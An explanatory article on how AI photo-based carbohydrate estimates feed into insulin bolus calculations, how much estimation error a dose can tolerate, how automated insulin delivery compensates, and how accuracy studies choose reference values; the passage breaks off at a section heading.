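# AI carbohydrate and calorie estimates in diabetes care: safety, validation and regulation

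## How a meal estimate becomes an insulin dose

Diabetes is a chronic condition in which the body makes too little insulin, or responds to it too weakly, to keep blood glucose in a healthy range. Insulin is a hormone from the pancreas that reduces the liver's release of glucose and lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood. In most people with diabetes, carbohydrate, the starch and sugar in food, raises blood glucose more than any other nutrient. Many who take insulin therefore match each mealtime dose to the grams of carbohydrate they are about to eat. Working out those grams is called carbohydrate counting. Phone apps and general AI models can now estimate the grams from a photograph of the meal, and some people use these estimates to dose insulin.

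According to *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* (McGill, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), about 40.1 million people in the United States had diabetes in 2023. About 5 to 10% of people with diabetes have type 1, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. They all need to take insulin, both around the clock and at meals. Roughly 90% have type 2, in which the body resists insulin and the pancreas loses capacity to make it over the years. Most people with type 2 manage it with diet, exercise and drugs other than insulin, but about 30% of adults with type 2 needed insulin in 2022.

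Insulin treatment usually combines basal insulin, which covers the night and the hours between meals, with boluses, which are doses of fast-acting insulin taken for a meal or to correct high glucose. As a rule of thumb from the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center, a patient-education service, basal insulin makes up 40 to 50% of the daily total and boluses the rest. A carbohydrate estimate affects only the mealtime bolus, so it doesn't change the dose for a person with type 2 diabetes who takes basal insulin alone.

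Not everyone who takes mealtime insulin counts carbohydrates. The American Diabetes Association, in its guideline chapter *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2025), classes carbohydrate counting as a more advanced skill and wants clinicians to assess a person's numeracy and interest before teaching it. People on fixed doses are advised to keep their carbohydrate intake steady from day to day, because their dose doesn't change with the meal. An estimate can still show them that today's lunch has twice the usual carbohydrate. Dosing by carbohydrate therefore applies to nearly everyone with type 1 diabetes, some people with insulin-treated type 2, and few others.

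### The bolus formula

The standard calculation has three terms:

**bolus = carbohydrate ÷ insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active**

The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers for a given person. The correction factor is how much one unit lowers that person's glucose. A clinician sets both, and the person or a calculator uses them to work out the dose at each meal.

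For example, someone whose ratio is 10 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units to cover a lunch containing 60 g. If their glucose before lunch is 220 mg/dL (12.2 mmol/L), their target is 120 mg/dL (6.7 mmol/L) and their correction factor is 50 mg/dL (2.8 mmol/L) per unit, the correction adds (220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2 units. This gives a total of 8 units, where the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center's calculation for the same lunch ends. If 1 unit taken for a mid-morning snack is still active, the dose drops to 7 units.

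That last subtraction matters because rapid-acting insulin often stays in the body for up to five hours after injection, as McGill and colleagues note. Someone who ignores this remaining insulin may take too much and risks hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL). Hypoglycaemia counts as severe when the person needs someone else's help. Diabetes Australia describes calculators that subtract active insulin from the correction part of the dose. For the lunch above, this also gives 7 units. The two methods can give different doses when glucose is already on target, because a calculator that never lets the correction fall below zero would not reduce the food part.

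The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio varies widely between people. One unit typically covers 12 to 15 g, but it can cover as little as 4 g or as much as 30 g or more, so the same 60 g lunch calls for 15 units in one person and 2 in another. The ratio can also vary by meal for the same person. In an example from the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center, it is 8 g per unit at breakfast, 15 g at lunch and 12 g at dinner, so a 60 g meal requires 7.5, 4 or 5 units respectively. A photo estimate supplies only the carbohydrate figure in the dose formula. The ratio then determines how many units a 10 g error adds or removes, and therefore how large an error the person can tolerate.

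Rounding makes the dose a little less precise still. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Insulin Bolus Calculator*, a worksheet for families, rounds to half units. For a child whose ratio is 20 g per unit and who needs no correction, 60 g of carbohydrate gives 3 units. An estimate of 66 g gives 3.3, which the worksheet also rounds to 3, while 68 g gives 3.4, which it rounds up to 3.5.

The formula does not include calories. A tablespoon of olive oil adds about 120 kcal to a salad but no carbohydrate, so it does not change the calculated dose. Fat and protein do affect glucose, often hours later. The American Diabetes Association's chapter recommends caution in raising doses to allow for them, and some pumps can split a bolus so that part of it is delivered over a longer period. Calorie estimates are useful for meal planning and weight loss. The same chapter recommends meal plans that take account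 of total calories, and weight loss of at least 5 to 7% for people with overweight or obesity. An app that is useful for those purposes may be of no use for dosing, and vice versa.

The first term can also be wrong if the tool and the person's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio use different definitions of carbohydrate. Some tools report net carbohydrate, usually total carbohydrate minus fibre. If a clinician set the ratio using total grams, a net figure for a bowl of lentils will produce too small a dose, even if the estimate is accurate.

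### Where the estimate enters

The simplest route is by hand, with no connection between the app and the insulin pen. A person photographs lunch, reads the app's carbohydrate estimate, such as 60 g, divides it by their insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio and dials the dose on the pen.

Many people instead type the figure into a dose calculator, which stores their settings and runs the formula. According to its manual, one widely known calculator needs a target glucose, insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, correction factor and insulin acting time from a healthcare professional, then current glucose and planned carbohydrate at each use (mySugr, 2022). The software tracks active insulin. It cannot check the carbohydrate figure, so it divides 60 g by the ratio in the same way whether the figure came from a food label or a guess.

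The remaining route is a meal announcement to an automated insulin delivery system. This system combines an insulin pump, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM, a worn sensor that reports glucose every few minutes) and an algorithm that adjusts insulin delivery based on the CGM readings. The algorithm handles background insulin and many corrections by itself, but generally not meals, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to catch a glucose rise that has already begun. As of October 2026, Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, still described these systems as reliant on announcements of meals and exercise. In most of them, the meal announcement is a number of grams of carbohydrate, which the pump converts into a bolus.

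The review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* singles out the iLet Bionic Pancreas, a commercial system that needs only body weight to start and does not use carbohydrate amounts in grams. The user picks the type of meal and marks it as "usual", "more" or "less". A photo estimate could help with that choice, but a wrong gram figure would not directly enter the dose calculation.

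The benefit of counting carbohydrate in precise grams seems to depend on the insulin delivery system. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* (2025) compares results on time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). Adolescents on the MiniMed 780G spent 80% of their time in range after a year of carbohydrate counting and 73% with simplified meal announcements. On the CamAPS system, the two methods gave similar results, at 70.7% and 69.9%. Developers are also trying to remove the need for meal announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviewed a small first feasibility study of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, which showed early signs that it may meet glucose targets without them. McGill and colleagues judge that fully automated approaches have not consistently matched a bolus based on counted carbohydrate,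 with glucose too high soon after the meal and sometimes too low later.

However a mealtime bolus is calculated, rapid-acting insulin may need to be given 15 to 20 minutes before eating, so the photograph shows what the person plans to eat. If they leave a third of the rice, an estimate that is accurate for the photographed food will overstate the carbohydrate they ate.

### From a photo to a number

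Tools estimate the grams of carbohydrate in a pictured meal in two ways. One is a dedicated pipeline, which separates the food from the plate and the table, then names each item. It estimates each item's volume, multiplies by density to get the weight, and calculates the carbohydrate from the amount per 100 g listed in a food composition database. Adding up the items gives the total for the meal. Kavak, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *AIDCare*, describe a diabetes platform from Kocaeli University in Türkiye that estimates volume from ordinary smartphone images and takes its nutrient values from American and Turkish food tables.

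Estimating the volume of food is the difficult step because a single photo has no reliable scale. A small bowl close to the lens can look like a large bowl further away. Developers have tried depth sensors, several photos from different angles, and a reference object of known size beside the plate, but all of these require more effort from the user than taking one photo.

Velombe, Bayraktar and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation*, built a module for the same platform that goes straight to weight:

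1. An image classifier assigns the photo to the most probable of 40 food categories.
2. The software fetches that food's nutrient values from a database.
3. A separate AI model estimates the portion in grams.
4. The user confirms or corrects both the food and the portion.
5. The software scales the carbohydrate to the confirmed portion and applies the user's ratio and correction factor to produce an advisory dose.

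The portion step's estimates were off by an average of 12.27 g of food. For cooked rice, which is about 28% carbohydrate, that error amounts to about 3.4 g of carbohydrate. For plain biscuits, at about 70%, it is closer to 9 g. The classifier always picks one of its 40 labels, so it misidentifies any dish outside the list as another food. Only the user's correction in step 4 then prevents the dose from being calculated with the wrong database entry.

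Multimodal language models are general AI models that accept images as well as text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can skip the visible steps, so the user sends a photo and a question and gets back a number. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) reports a test of eight such models on photographs from a feeding trial and includes the exact prompts. In one, the model receives a single photo taken before the meal and must reply with only six numbers: the energy served, the energy that will be left over, the energy eaten, and the protein, carbohydrate and fat eaten.

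The carbohydrate figure therefore comes without a food name, a weight or a database entry. If it is wrong, the user cannot tell whether the model mistook couscous for quinoa or misjudged the size of the bowl. The model must also guess before the meal how much food will be left uneaten. Sometimes the reply contains no usable number. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned ten malformed replies, while the other seven models returned none. A user can ask for an itemised list with weights to check, but those weights are also the model's estimates, not measurements.

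Some systems combine the two designs. For example, Velombe and colleagues' pipeline uses a multimodal language model to estimate portions. A shopper comparing apps will rarely learn which design each one uses.

### What the camera misses

A photo can't show everything that determines a meal's carbohydrate content. A can of regular cola poured into a glass contains about 35 g of sugar, while the diet version looks the same and contains none. At a ratio of 10 g per unit of insulin, their doses differ by 3.5 units. Two tablespoons of barbecue sauce can add 15 g of carbohydrate to a piece of chicken that otherwise has almost none. Kavak and colleagues list layered foods, mixed dishes, hidden fats and uncertain depth among the hurdles for image-based estimates. For example, a photo of a lasagne shows the top layer, and the model has to infer the rest from what lasagnes usually contain.

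Density can't be seen either. Suppose a tool correctly measures 300 mL of cooked rice. Loosely heaped, the rice might weigh 200 g and contain 56 g of carbohydrate, but pressed down, it might weigh 250 g and contain 70 g. For the person in the lunch example, that 14 g difference changes the dose by 1.4 units of insulin, even though the tool got both the food and the volume right.

Mistaking one food for another can matter more for calorie counting than for insulin dosing. In *Carbohydrate Counting in the AI Era*, dietitian Christine Craig reports that a meal app mistook her hummus for peanut butter. On ordinary food-table values, 30 g of hummus has about 4 g of carbohydrate and 50 kcal, while the same amount of peanut butter has 6 or 7 g and nearly 180 kcal. The difference of 2 or 3 g of carbohydrate is negligible for dosing, but the mistake more than triples the calories logged.

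Craig notes that estimates from photos improve when users add weights and descriptions. Some tools use text alone. At a 2026 diabetes conference, Yao Qin of the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented NutriBench, which turns a typed description of a meal into grams of carbohydrate with a confidence score. AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026) reported that Qin, who has type 1 diabetes, described looking up each food and adding the figures, but said she will often "just do a random guess". A typed description can specify diet cola, which a photo cannot distinguish from regular cola, but typing takes time that people use the camera to save.

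### Diary, estimator, recommender

Three kinds of product can handle the same meal and look much alike on a phone, but their final outputs differ. One produces a record, another a number of grams, and the third a number of insulin units.

The Smart Food Log, a food diary in the app for the Dexcom G7 continuous glucose monitor, uses AI to describe photographed meals. When Craig reviewed it, it gave no detailed carbohydrate or nutrient analysis, so a user given the description "chicken with rice and salad" would still have to estimate the carbohydrate before calculating a bolus. She nevertheless found the log helpful because clients and dietitians could see which food was behind a glucose curve.

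Carbohydrate estimators such as SNAQ and SnapCalorie identify the foods in a meal, estimate the portions and return a nutritional breakdown that includes grams of carbohydrate. A user can enter that figure into an insulin dose formula whether or not the developer intended this use. The estimator has no insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, glucose reading or record of active insulin that might reveal an absurd result.

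A dose recommender calculates how many units of insulin to take. The mySugr calculator is one, although it does not use photographs, and so is the module by Velombe and colleagues, which has a built-in estimator. Several apps show meal photos beside CGM readings and insulin records so that users can see how they respond to different foods. Unless such an app also calculates a dose, it is not a recommender, and the user still has to decide on the dose. Regulators make their own distinction, based largely on how the maker presents the product's purpose.

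A general chatbot can move between these categories in a single conversation. It serves as a diary when asked to describe lunch and as an estimator when asked for the carbohydrate. If the user then types "my ratio is 10, how much insulin?", the chatbot can give a dose without any clinician-entered settings, and it won't account for insulin still active from the morning snack unless the user mentions it.

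## How much carbohydrate error a dose can tolerate

Overestimating a meal by 20 g of carbohydrate can add 2 units of insulin to one person's dose and less than 1 unit to another's. The smaller excess can be more dangerous, because one unit lowers glucose much further in some people than in others. An error is dose-relevant if it is large enough to move a person's glucose from its target to outside the usual range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL).

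### From grams to glucose

The size of the shift follows from the bolus formula. If an estimate is 20 g too high, the food part of the dose is too high by 20 g divided by the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, a step that Velombe and colleagues write into the equations of their dosing module. Each surplus unit then lowers glucose by the correction factor. This gives:

**glucose shift ≈ correction factor × error in grams ÷ insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio**

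An overestimate pushes glucose down by this amount and an underestimate leaves it that much higher.

For an adult with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit and a correction factor of 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL) per unit, a 20 g overestimate adds 2 units of insulin and lowers glucose by about 5.0 mmol/L (90 mg/dL). For a small child with a ratio of 25 g per unit and a correction factor of 8 mmol/L (144 mg/dL) per unit, the same overestimate adds only 0.8 units but lowers glucose by about 6.4 mmol/L (115 mg/dL). If the right dose would have brought both to 6.7 mmol/L, the calculated levels are 1.7 mmol/L for the adult and 0.3 mmol/L for the child. These aren't forecasts, since the liver releases some glucose as levels fall and someone would usually give sugar, but a 20 g overestimate is far too large for either person.

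The correction factor divided by the ratio is how far one gram of carbohydrate raises a person's glucose when no insulin covers it. This is 0.25 mmol/L in this adult and 0.32 mmol/L in the child, whose smaller body dilutes the same gram less. Meal size doesn't affect the calculation, so a 10 g error shifts glucose as far on a 20 g snack as on a 90 g dinner. An error in grams is therefore more informative for dosing than a percentage.

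A fixed insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is only approximately right. In *The relationship between meal carbohydrate quantity and the insulin to carbohydrate ratio*, Cordon, Smart and colleagues (2021) found that the ratio young people need to keep glucose steady changes as meals get larger. A person's ratio can also be set incorrectly. In *Beyond Glycated Hemoglobin*, a study of adults on a carbohydrate-counting course, the average ratio after individual adjustment was 7.9 g per unit. A common starting rule, 500 divided by the total daily insulin dose, would have put it at about 14. For a 60 g meal, those ratios give doses of 7.6 and 4.3 units. That difference would remain even with a perfect photo estimate, and it is as large as the dosing error from miscounting 26 g of carbohydrate at the adjusted ratio.

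### What happened when children ate the wrong amount

In *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control*, Smart, Ross and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of carbohydrate errors. On three consecutive days, 31 children and adolescents aged 9 to 16 ate lunches containing 50, 60 or 70 g of carbohydrate, in random order. Each took the same insulin dose every day, calculated for 60 g using their usual insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. Seventeen used pumps and 14 used injections, and all wore glucose sensors.

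For two and a half hours, neither glucose nor the number of hypoglycaemic episodes differed significantly between the lunches. After that, glucose was higher with the 70 g lunch, by up to 1.9 mmol/L at three hours, but stayed within the glucose targets then in use. Smart and colleagues concluded that one insulin dose can cover a range of carbohydrate amounts.

In 2012, Smart's group tested a wider range of errors in 34 young people aged 8 to 17, who took their insulin dose for 60 g of carbohydrate with breakfasts containing 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 g, all with the same fat, protein and fibre. The 40 g breakfast, equivalent to a 20 g overestimate, caused significantly more hypoglycaemia than any of the others. King, Lopez and Smart, in *Current issues in the dietary management of children and young people*, put the chance of a low between two and three hours after eating it at 31%. With the 80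 g breakfast, glucose was more likely to reach 12 mmol/L or above. The group advised estimating carbohydrate to within 10 g of the true amount.

No one ate a meal with 45 g of carbohydrate, so the overestimate at which hypoglycaemia becomes common can only be placed between 10 g and 20 g.

### Where the 10 g rule stops working

*Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* reports that accepting an error of 10 g per meal or snack has become common practice, based on the 2009 experiment. A few test meals are limited evidence for such a general rule. No toddlers or adults took part, every meal contained close to 60 g of carbohydrate, and in 2009 the researchers also standardised the children's activity. Both experiments followed glucose for about three hours, but rapid-acting insulin can work for up to five, so a low in the fourth hour would not have been counted.

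The margin for error also depends on glucose before the meal. Suppose the adult in the example starts lunch at 4.5 mmol/L and uses a calculator that never lets the correction fall below zero. A dose that exactly matches the carbohydrate returns glucose to about 4.5, only 0.6 mmol/L above the hypoglycaemia threshold. At 0.25 mmol/L per gram, an overestimate of 2 or 3 g is enough to cross it. Someone who starts at 9 mmol/L and skips the correction could overestimate by 20 g and still finish just inside the range.

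The error on a food label can be as large as the error a dose can tolerate, even before an app adds its own. King and colleagues cite a difference of up to 45% between the carbohydrate on a label and the carbohydrate in the product, which could be 18 g on a packet labelled 40 g.

The rule is too strict in one respect. An estimator that is wrong by the same proportion at every meal does less harm than its error in grams suggests, because adjusting the person's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio can compensate for it. If an app always reads 20% low, it will report a 60 g meal as 48 g, and glucose will run high after meals until the clinician changes the ratio from 10 to 8 g per unit. The app's 48 g then gives 6 units, the right dose. But if the person takes the true 60 g from a food label, the new ratio gives 7.5 units, 1.5 too many. Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified meal announcement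 study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, suggest that the consistency of a person's counting error may matter more than its size.

### A limit for each person

Since the shift depends on personal settings, so does the tolerable error. Amorim, Miranda and Abreu (2023), in *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors*, calculate it by turning the shift formula around:

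**largest safe error = insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio ÷ correction factor × distance from target glucose to the nearer limit of the range**

They use a target of 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L), which makes the lower limit the nearer one, 30 mg/dL away. The adult in the example can therefore tolerate an error of 6.7 g and the child 5.2 g. Raising the target to 120 mg/dL (6.7 mmol/L) increases these tolerable errors to about 11 g and 9 g. With the 100 mg/dL target and the average settings of the adults in *Beyond Glycated Hemoglobin*, the tolerable error is just under 5 g, so even an adult can have a narrow margin.

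Amorim and colleagues tested the method in a type 1 diabetes simulator with 33 virtual patients, a third of them children. The limits averaged 9.13 g, close to Smart's rule, but ranged from 5.37 to 16.55 g. Average settings give a limit of about 7 g for the children and about 11 g for the adults. With the adolescents' settings, a 10 g error would shift glucose by about 1.8 mmol/L. Smart's 2009 experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of 2.2 mmol/L at two hours, so it could easily have missed a shift of 1.8 mmol/L.

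Each virtual patient ate 450 meals over 90 days, first with perfect counting and then with nine patterns of error. Among patients whose glucose never left the range under perfect counting, errors inside the personal limit reduced time in range by less than 1 percentage point. Errors centred on the limit or beyond reduced it by up to 5 points. The worst pattern of overestimates raised time below range by 5 points, and guidelines recommend keeping the total below 4%.

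The simulation's conditions were close to ideal. It left out exercise, fat, and insulin still active from earlier doses, and Amorim and colleagues dropped five patients whose glucose went out of range too often even with perfect carbohydrate counting. For a real person whose insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is slightly off, the safe interval is probably narrower than the formula gives.

### Why overestimates are more urgent

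In the same simulation, underestimates often reduced time in range more than overestimates did. When the analysis included patients with slightly less perfect control, the largest underestimates increased time above range by almost 13 percentage points. Amorim and colleagues attribute this to the glucose peak one to two hours after eating. Their formula does not account for that peak because it covers only the level at which glucose settles afterwards.

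Overestimates are still the more urgent problem, because a single insulin dose that is too large can cause severe hypoglycaemia, with confusion, seizures, loss of consciousness or death within hours. After an underestimate, the person can usually take a correction dose once they see the high reading. But an app that underestimates every meal can also cause harm, because high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over years, and this damage accounts for most of the illness and death associated with diabetes.

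Caregivers have some time to correct an overestimate. King and colleagues advise them that hypoglycaemia is unlikely until two to three hours after the meal. A parent who realises at one o'clock that lunch contained 40 g of carbohydrate, not the estimated 60 g, can give the missing 20 g as bread or juice. After a late dinner, hypoglycaemia from the same error would occur around midnight, when parent and child may both be asleep.

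### When the carbohydrate count is right and glucose still rises

Fat and protein can push glucose out of range even when the carbohydrate estimate is exact. *Splitting Mealtime Insulin Doses for Mixed Fat and Protein Meals* describes two effects of a high-fat meal. Soon after eating, the stomach empties more slowly, so carbohydrate reaches the blood late. Some hours later, the body responds less well to insulin. Large amounts of protein also raise glucose, and the effects of fat and protein add up, as Smart's group reported in children in 2013.

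*Macronutrient Intake in Children and Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes* cites a systematic review suggesting about 30% more insulin for meals with over 30 g of fat, or with over 15 g of fat and over 25 g of protein. If the adult in the example eats a pizza with 60 g of carbohydrate and over 30 g of fat, the standard formula gives 6 units, while the review's adjustment raises the dose to 7.8. Even with a correct carbohydrate count, the standard dose can therefore be 1.8 units too low, the same shortfall as underestimating the carbohydrate by 18 g. Someone who sees a glucose reading of 13 mmol/L four hours later may blame the app and add carbohydrate to its next estimate, which could lead to too much insulin if the next meal is plain rice.

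Extra insulin for fat and protein can cause hypoglycaemia. King and colleagues report a study in which 35% of children had hypoglycaemia when their doses followed an algorithm that counted fat and protein. Insulin taken all at once can act before the carbohydrate has left a slowly emptying stomach.

### Does automated insulin delivery make precision unnecessary?

Most of the evidence so far concerns people whose dose is final once they have taken it. An automated system keeps adjusting insulin after the meal, so it could in principle compensate for a bad estimate. If it does, a 10 or 20 g error is little cause for concern.

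The best evidence for this view comes from trials of simplified meal announcement, in which people pick a meal size instead of counting grams. *Simple Meal Bolusing on Automated Insulin Delivery* (Sawyer, 2026) reviews these trials and presents a new one. Several of the trials tested for non-inferiority, meaning the results had to rule out a loss of time in range larger than a preset margin.

| Participants and system | Simplified entry | Time in range, simplified | Time in range, counting | Outcome |
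|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 adolescents, MiniMed 780G, 12 weeks | Three personal presets | 73.5% | 80.3% | Counting better |
| 30 adults, research system, 3 weeks per method | Four sizes, same for everyone | 70.5% | 74.1% | Non-inferiority not shown (4-point margin) |
| 43 people aged 12–20, CamAPS FX, 3 months per method | Four personal sizes | 69.9% | 70.7% | Non-inferior (5-point margin) |
| 14 adults, MiniMed 780G, 3–4 weeks per simplified method | One preset for every meal | 75.4% | 77.7% | No significant difference |
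| The same 14 adults | One, two or three times the preset | 80.5% | 77.7% | Simplified better |
| 31 people aged 14–26, three commercial systems, 4 weeks per method | 30, 60 or 90 g | 64.2% | 66.0% | Non-inferior (5-point margin) |

In Sawyer's trial, the last row, simplified entry reduced time in range by 1.7 percentage points and did not increase hypoglycaemia. According to notes of the talk from T1D Exchange, a US diabetes organisation, half the participants said that bolusing for meals never felt burdensome with the simple method, compared with 10% when they counted. Their main complaint was that there was no smaller number for snacks. Sawyer argues that requiring precise counting could keep teenagers from getting these systems. In a survey of 192 pump prescribers, 80% considered the ability to count carbohydrates important.

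Adults with type 2 diabetes seem to tolerate even larger errors. In a 13-week trial of the Control-IQ+ system that Sawyer also reviewed, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points in participants who counted carbohydrates, 1.1 in those who entered preset amounts and 0.8 in those who took fixed doses. However, participants could choose their method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

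These results support the objection less than they appear to, because in most of the trials "counting" meant ordinary, inaccurate counting. In Sawyer's trial, 90% of participants had previously made educated guesses, and they received only basic re-education before the counting period. Participants in the CamAPS trial, run by Laesser and colleagues, were off by an average of 23 g in a picture quiz. Both trials show that rough categories do about as well as rough counts. In the 12-week MiniMed trial, which excluded people whose estimates were off by more than 20%, counting did better by 6.8 points. Precision may not fully explain that difference, since the preset group also took fewer mealtime boluses, 3.7 a day against 5.1.

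The choice of meal-size categories matters too. *A Randomized Crossover Trial to Compare Automated Insulin Delivery (the Artificial Pancreas)* (Haidar, Legault and colleagues, 2023), the adult trial on a research system, used the same four meal sizes for everyone. Laesser and colleagues used each participant's three-day food record, defining a medium meal as that person's average and a large one as 150% of it.

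### What a pump can and cannot undo

A pump compensates for an underestimate by adding insulin, though the extra insulin arrives late. In the CamAPS trial, the algorithm automatically delivered 36.4 units a day with simplified entry and 33.6 with counting. Medtronic (2023), which makes the MiniMed 780G, reports that automatic corrections made up twice the share of boluses in the preset group of the 12-week trial. Laesser and colleagues consider presets safest when they are slightly below what the person actually eats.

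After an overestimate, the pump can only withhold insulin it has yet to deliver, because it cannot take back a bolus. If the adult in the example receives 1 unit of background insulin an hour, the pump must stop delivery for two hours to offset 2 surplus units. For the child, at perhaps 0.2 units an hour, offsetting 0.8 units takes four hours. Someone who injects long-acting insulin once a day can't withhold it in this way and has to eat instead.

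Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, measured how much of a bolus error a closed-loop system can offset. Ten adults ate a 45 g breakfast twice, once with a bolus for 35 g and once with a bolus for 65 g, a 20 g overestimate. The median bolus was 4.8 units for 35 g and 8.4 units for 65 g. Over the next four hours, the system delivered 5.7 units of background insulin after the smaller bolus and 4.3 after the larger one, offsetting roughly 1.4 of the 3.6 extra units, mostly between the second and third hours. Another ten adults ate a 75 g breakfast with a bolus for 65 or 95 g.

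Overestimating did not significantly increase the time below 4.0 mmol/L with either breakfast. Gingras and colleagues concluded that the system can probably avoid hypoglycaemia when someone picks the wrong meal size. But all three hypoglycaemic episodes in the study followed overestimates, and all came three to four hours after the meal, too late for Smart's experiments to have detected them. The system could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, whereas the commercial systems in the table deliver only insulin. It had another protection that a typical user may lack, a cap on each meal bolus at 21% of the person's total daily insulin, which reduced the overestimated dose in seven of the ten people who ate the larger breakfast. Many participants also started with high glucose, so it had further to fall before becoming too low. However, Gingras and colleagues cite an earlier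 study in which an insulin-only system safely handled a 30% overestimate.

Overestimating carbohydrate can't make a bolus too large if the person never requests one. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial in which 16 adolescents used three methods for three days each: entering grams, choosing a meal size and announcing nothing. Time in range was similar with all three, at 80 to 83%. Glucose was below 3.0 mmol/L for 1.05% of the time with gram entry and 0.0% with the other two methods. The trial was too small to be conclusive, but its results fit the fact that a pump can deliver more insulin later but can't remove what it has already delivered.

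Automated delivery therefore makes moderate underestimates much less important and helps with small overestimates. The results of the simplified announcement trials cannot be generalized to photo estimates in general, because a meal-size button limits how wrong the entry can be. In the CamAPS trial, a person whose average meal was 55 g could enter at most about 83 g by choosing "large". An AI model has no such limit, so if it estimates a 50 g meal at 130 g, the adult in the example gets 13 units instead of 5. Capping the bolus at 21% of a 48-unit total daily dose would reduce it to about 10 units, still twice what the meal needs.

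## Accuracy against a reference value and against people's own estimates

The accuracy of a carbohydrate estimate is its closeness to a reference value, the figure that a study takes as the meal's true content. An average error of 6 g means something different for an app that judged photographs of food than for a chatbot that read a list of ingredients with their weights, because only the app had to estimate portions. To interpret an error figure, a reader needs to know what information the tool received and what the researchers checked its answer against.

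### Which figure counts as true

Chemical analysis of the food would give the best reference value, but researchers more often weigh each ingredient and multiply its weight by the carbohydrate content listed in a food table. In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026) used this method in Singapore. They describe it as widely accepted but not a true gold standard, especially for mixed dishes whose recipes vary. They dropped 12 of the 162 foods they collected, including some cakes and buns, because no database listed their carbohydrate content.

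Even when a portion is weighed, its carbohydrate estimate can vary with the food table used. Vasiloglou, Mougiakakou and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation*, found that six dietitians tended to underestimate the carbohydrate in broccoli. This may be because carbohydrate-counting guidelines list 5 g for a cup of vegetables, while the US database used for the reference value lists 11.2 g for a cup of cooked broccoli. A dietitian who followed the guidelines exactly would have underestimated each cup by about 6 g.

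Labels are a convenient reference for packaged food, but according to King and colleagues they can differ from the contents by up to 45%. Using them as the reference can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Lian and colleagues analysed 150 items, including 44 packaged foods with reference values from their labels. On these 44, NutriDish, a photo app, had a median error of 0.1 g, which is far too small to come from judging portion size visually. The carbohydrate figures were not visible in the photos, and the researchers suspect that the app's training data included common packaged products. If so, the app recognised the packet and returned something close to the label's figure. Without these items, the app's average error rises from 5.9 g to about 7.2 g, and the share of estimates within 10 g of the reference falls from 81% to 76%.

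A dietitian's calculation from a food diary is a weaker reference value than weighing the food, because the dietitian never sees the food. If someone eats a cup and a half of rice but writes down "one cup", the dietitian's figure will also be too low, and the person's own estimate will look more accurate than it was.

The weakest reference is a dietitian's estimate from a photograph. O’Hara, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, asked seven dietitians for quick estimates of 38 pictured meals. Agreement on carbohydrate among the dietitians and ChatGPT-4 was 0.31, on a scale where 1 means identical answers, and leaving ChatGPT-4 out made no significant difference. Three of the seven dietitians never estimate carbohydrate in their work, which may partly explain the low agreement. The six dietitians in the study by Vasiloglou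 and colleagues all had at least five years' experience of carbohydrate counting, and they agreed much more closely (0.86). Even so, their estimates differed from the weighed values by 14.9 g on average, and only 35% of their errors were within 10 g. If a study used such estimates as its reference, an app that was exactly right would appear to be wrong by about 15 g a meal.

Even a carefully calculated reference value can cause a tool's answer to be counted as an error. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, examined 30 errors they had noted in ChatGPT's answers and attributed ten to the reference values, for example to the choice of database or to rounding.

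### What an average percentage hides

Studies summarise errors with measures such as bias, mean absolute error and limits of agreement. Bias is the average signed error, which shows whether a tool tends to overestimate or underestimate. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, whatever its direction. If an app overestimates the carbohydrate in one meal by 20 g and underestimates the next by 20 g, its bias is zero but its mean absolute error is 20 g. Limits of agreement give the range expected to hold about 95% of the individual differences from the reference value, so they are the best guide of the three to how large the error could be at a single meal.

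Many studies also report a mean percentage error, which is of little use to someone who doses insulin by grams of carbohydrate. NutriDish was off by 21% on simple foods such as fruit or plain rice and by 24% on composite meals, but its average error in grams was more than twice as large on composite meals (8.6 g, compared with 4.1 g). At an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit, those errors correspond to about 0.9 and 0.4 units of insulin.

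Very small meals distort the average percentage error further. An estimate of 9 g for a salad containing 3 g is 200% too high, but that 6 g error matters less than a 10% error on a plate of pasta containing 80 g, which is 8 g. An absolute percentage also omits the direction of the error, which determines whether glucose is likely to end up too low or too high.

### How far off people are

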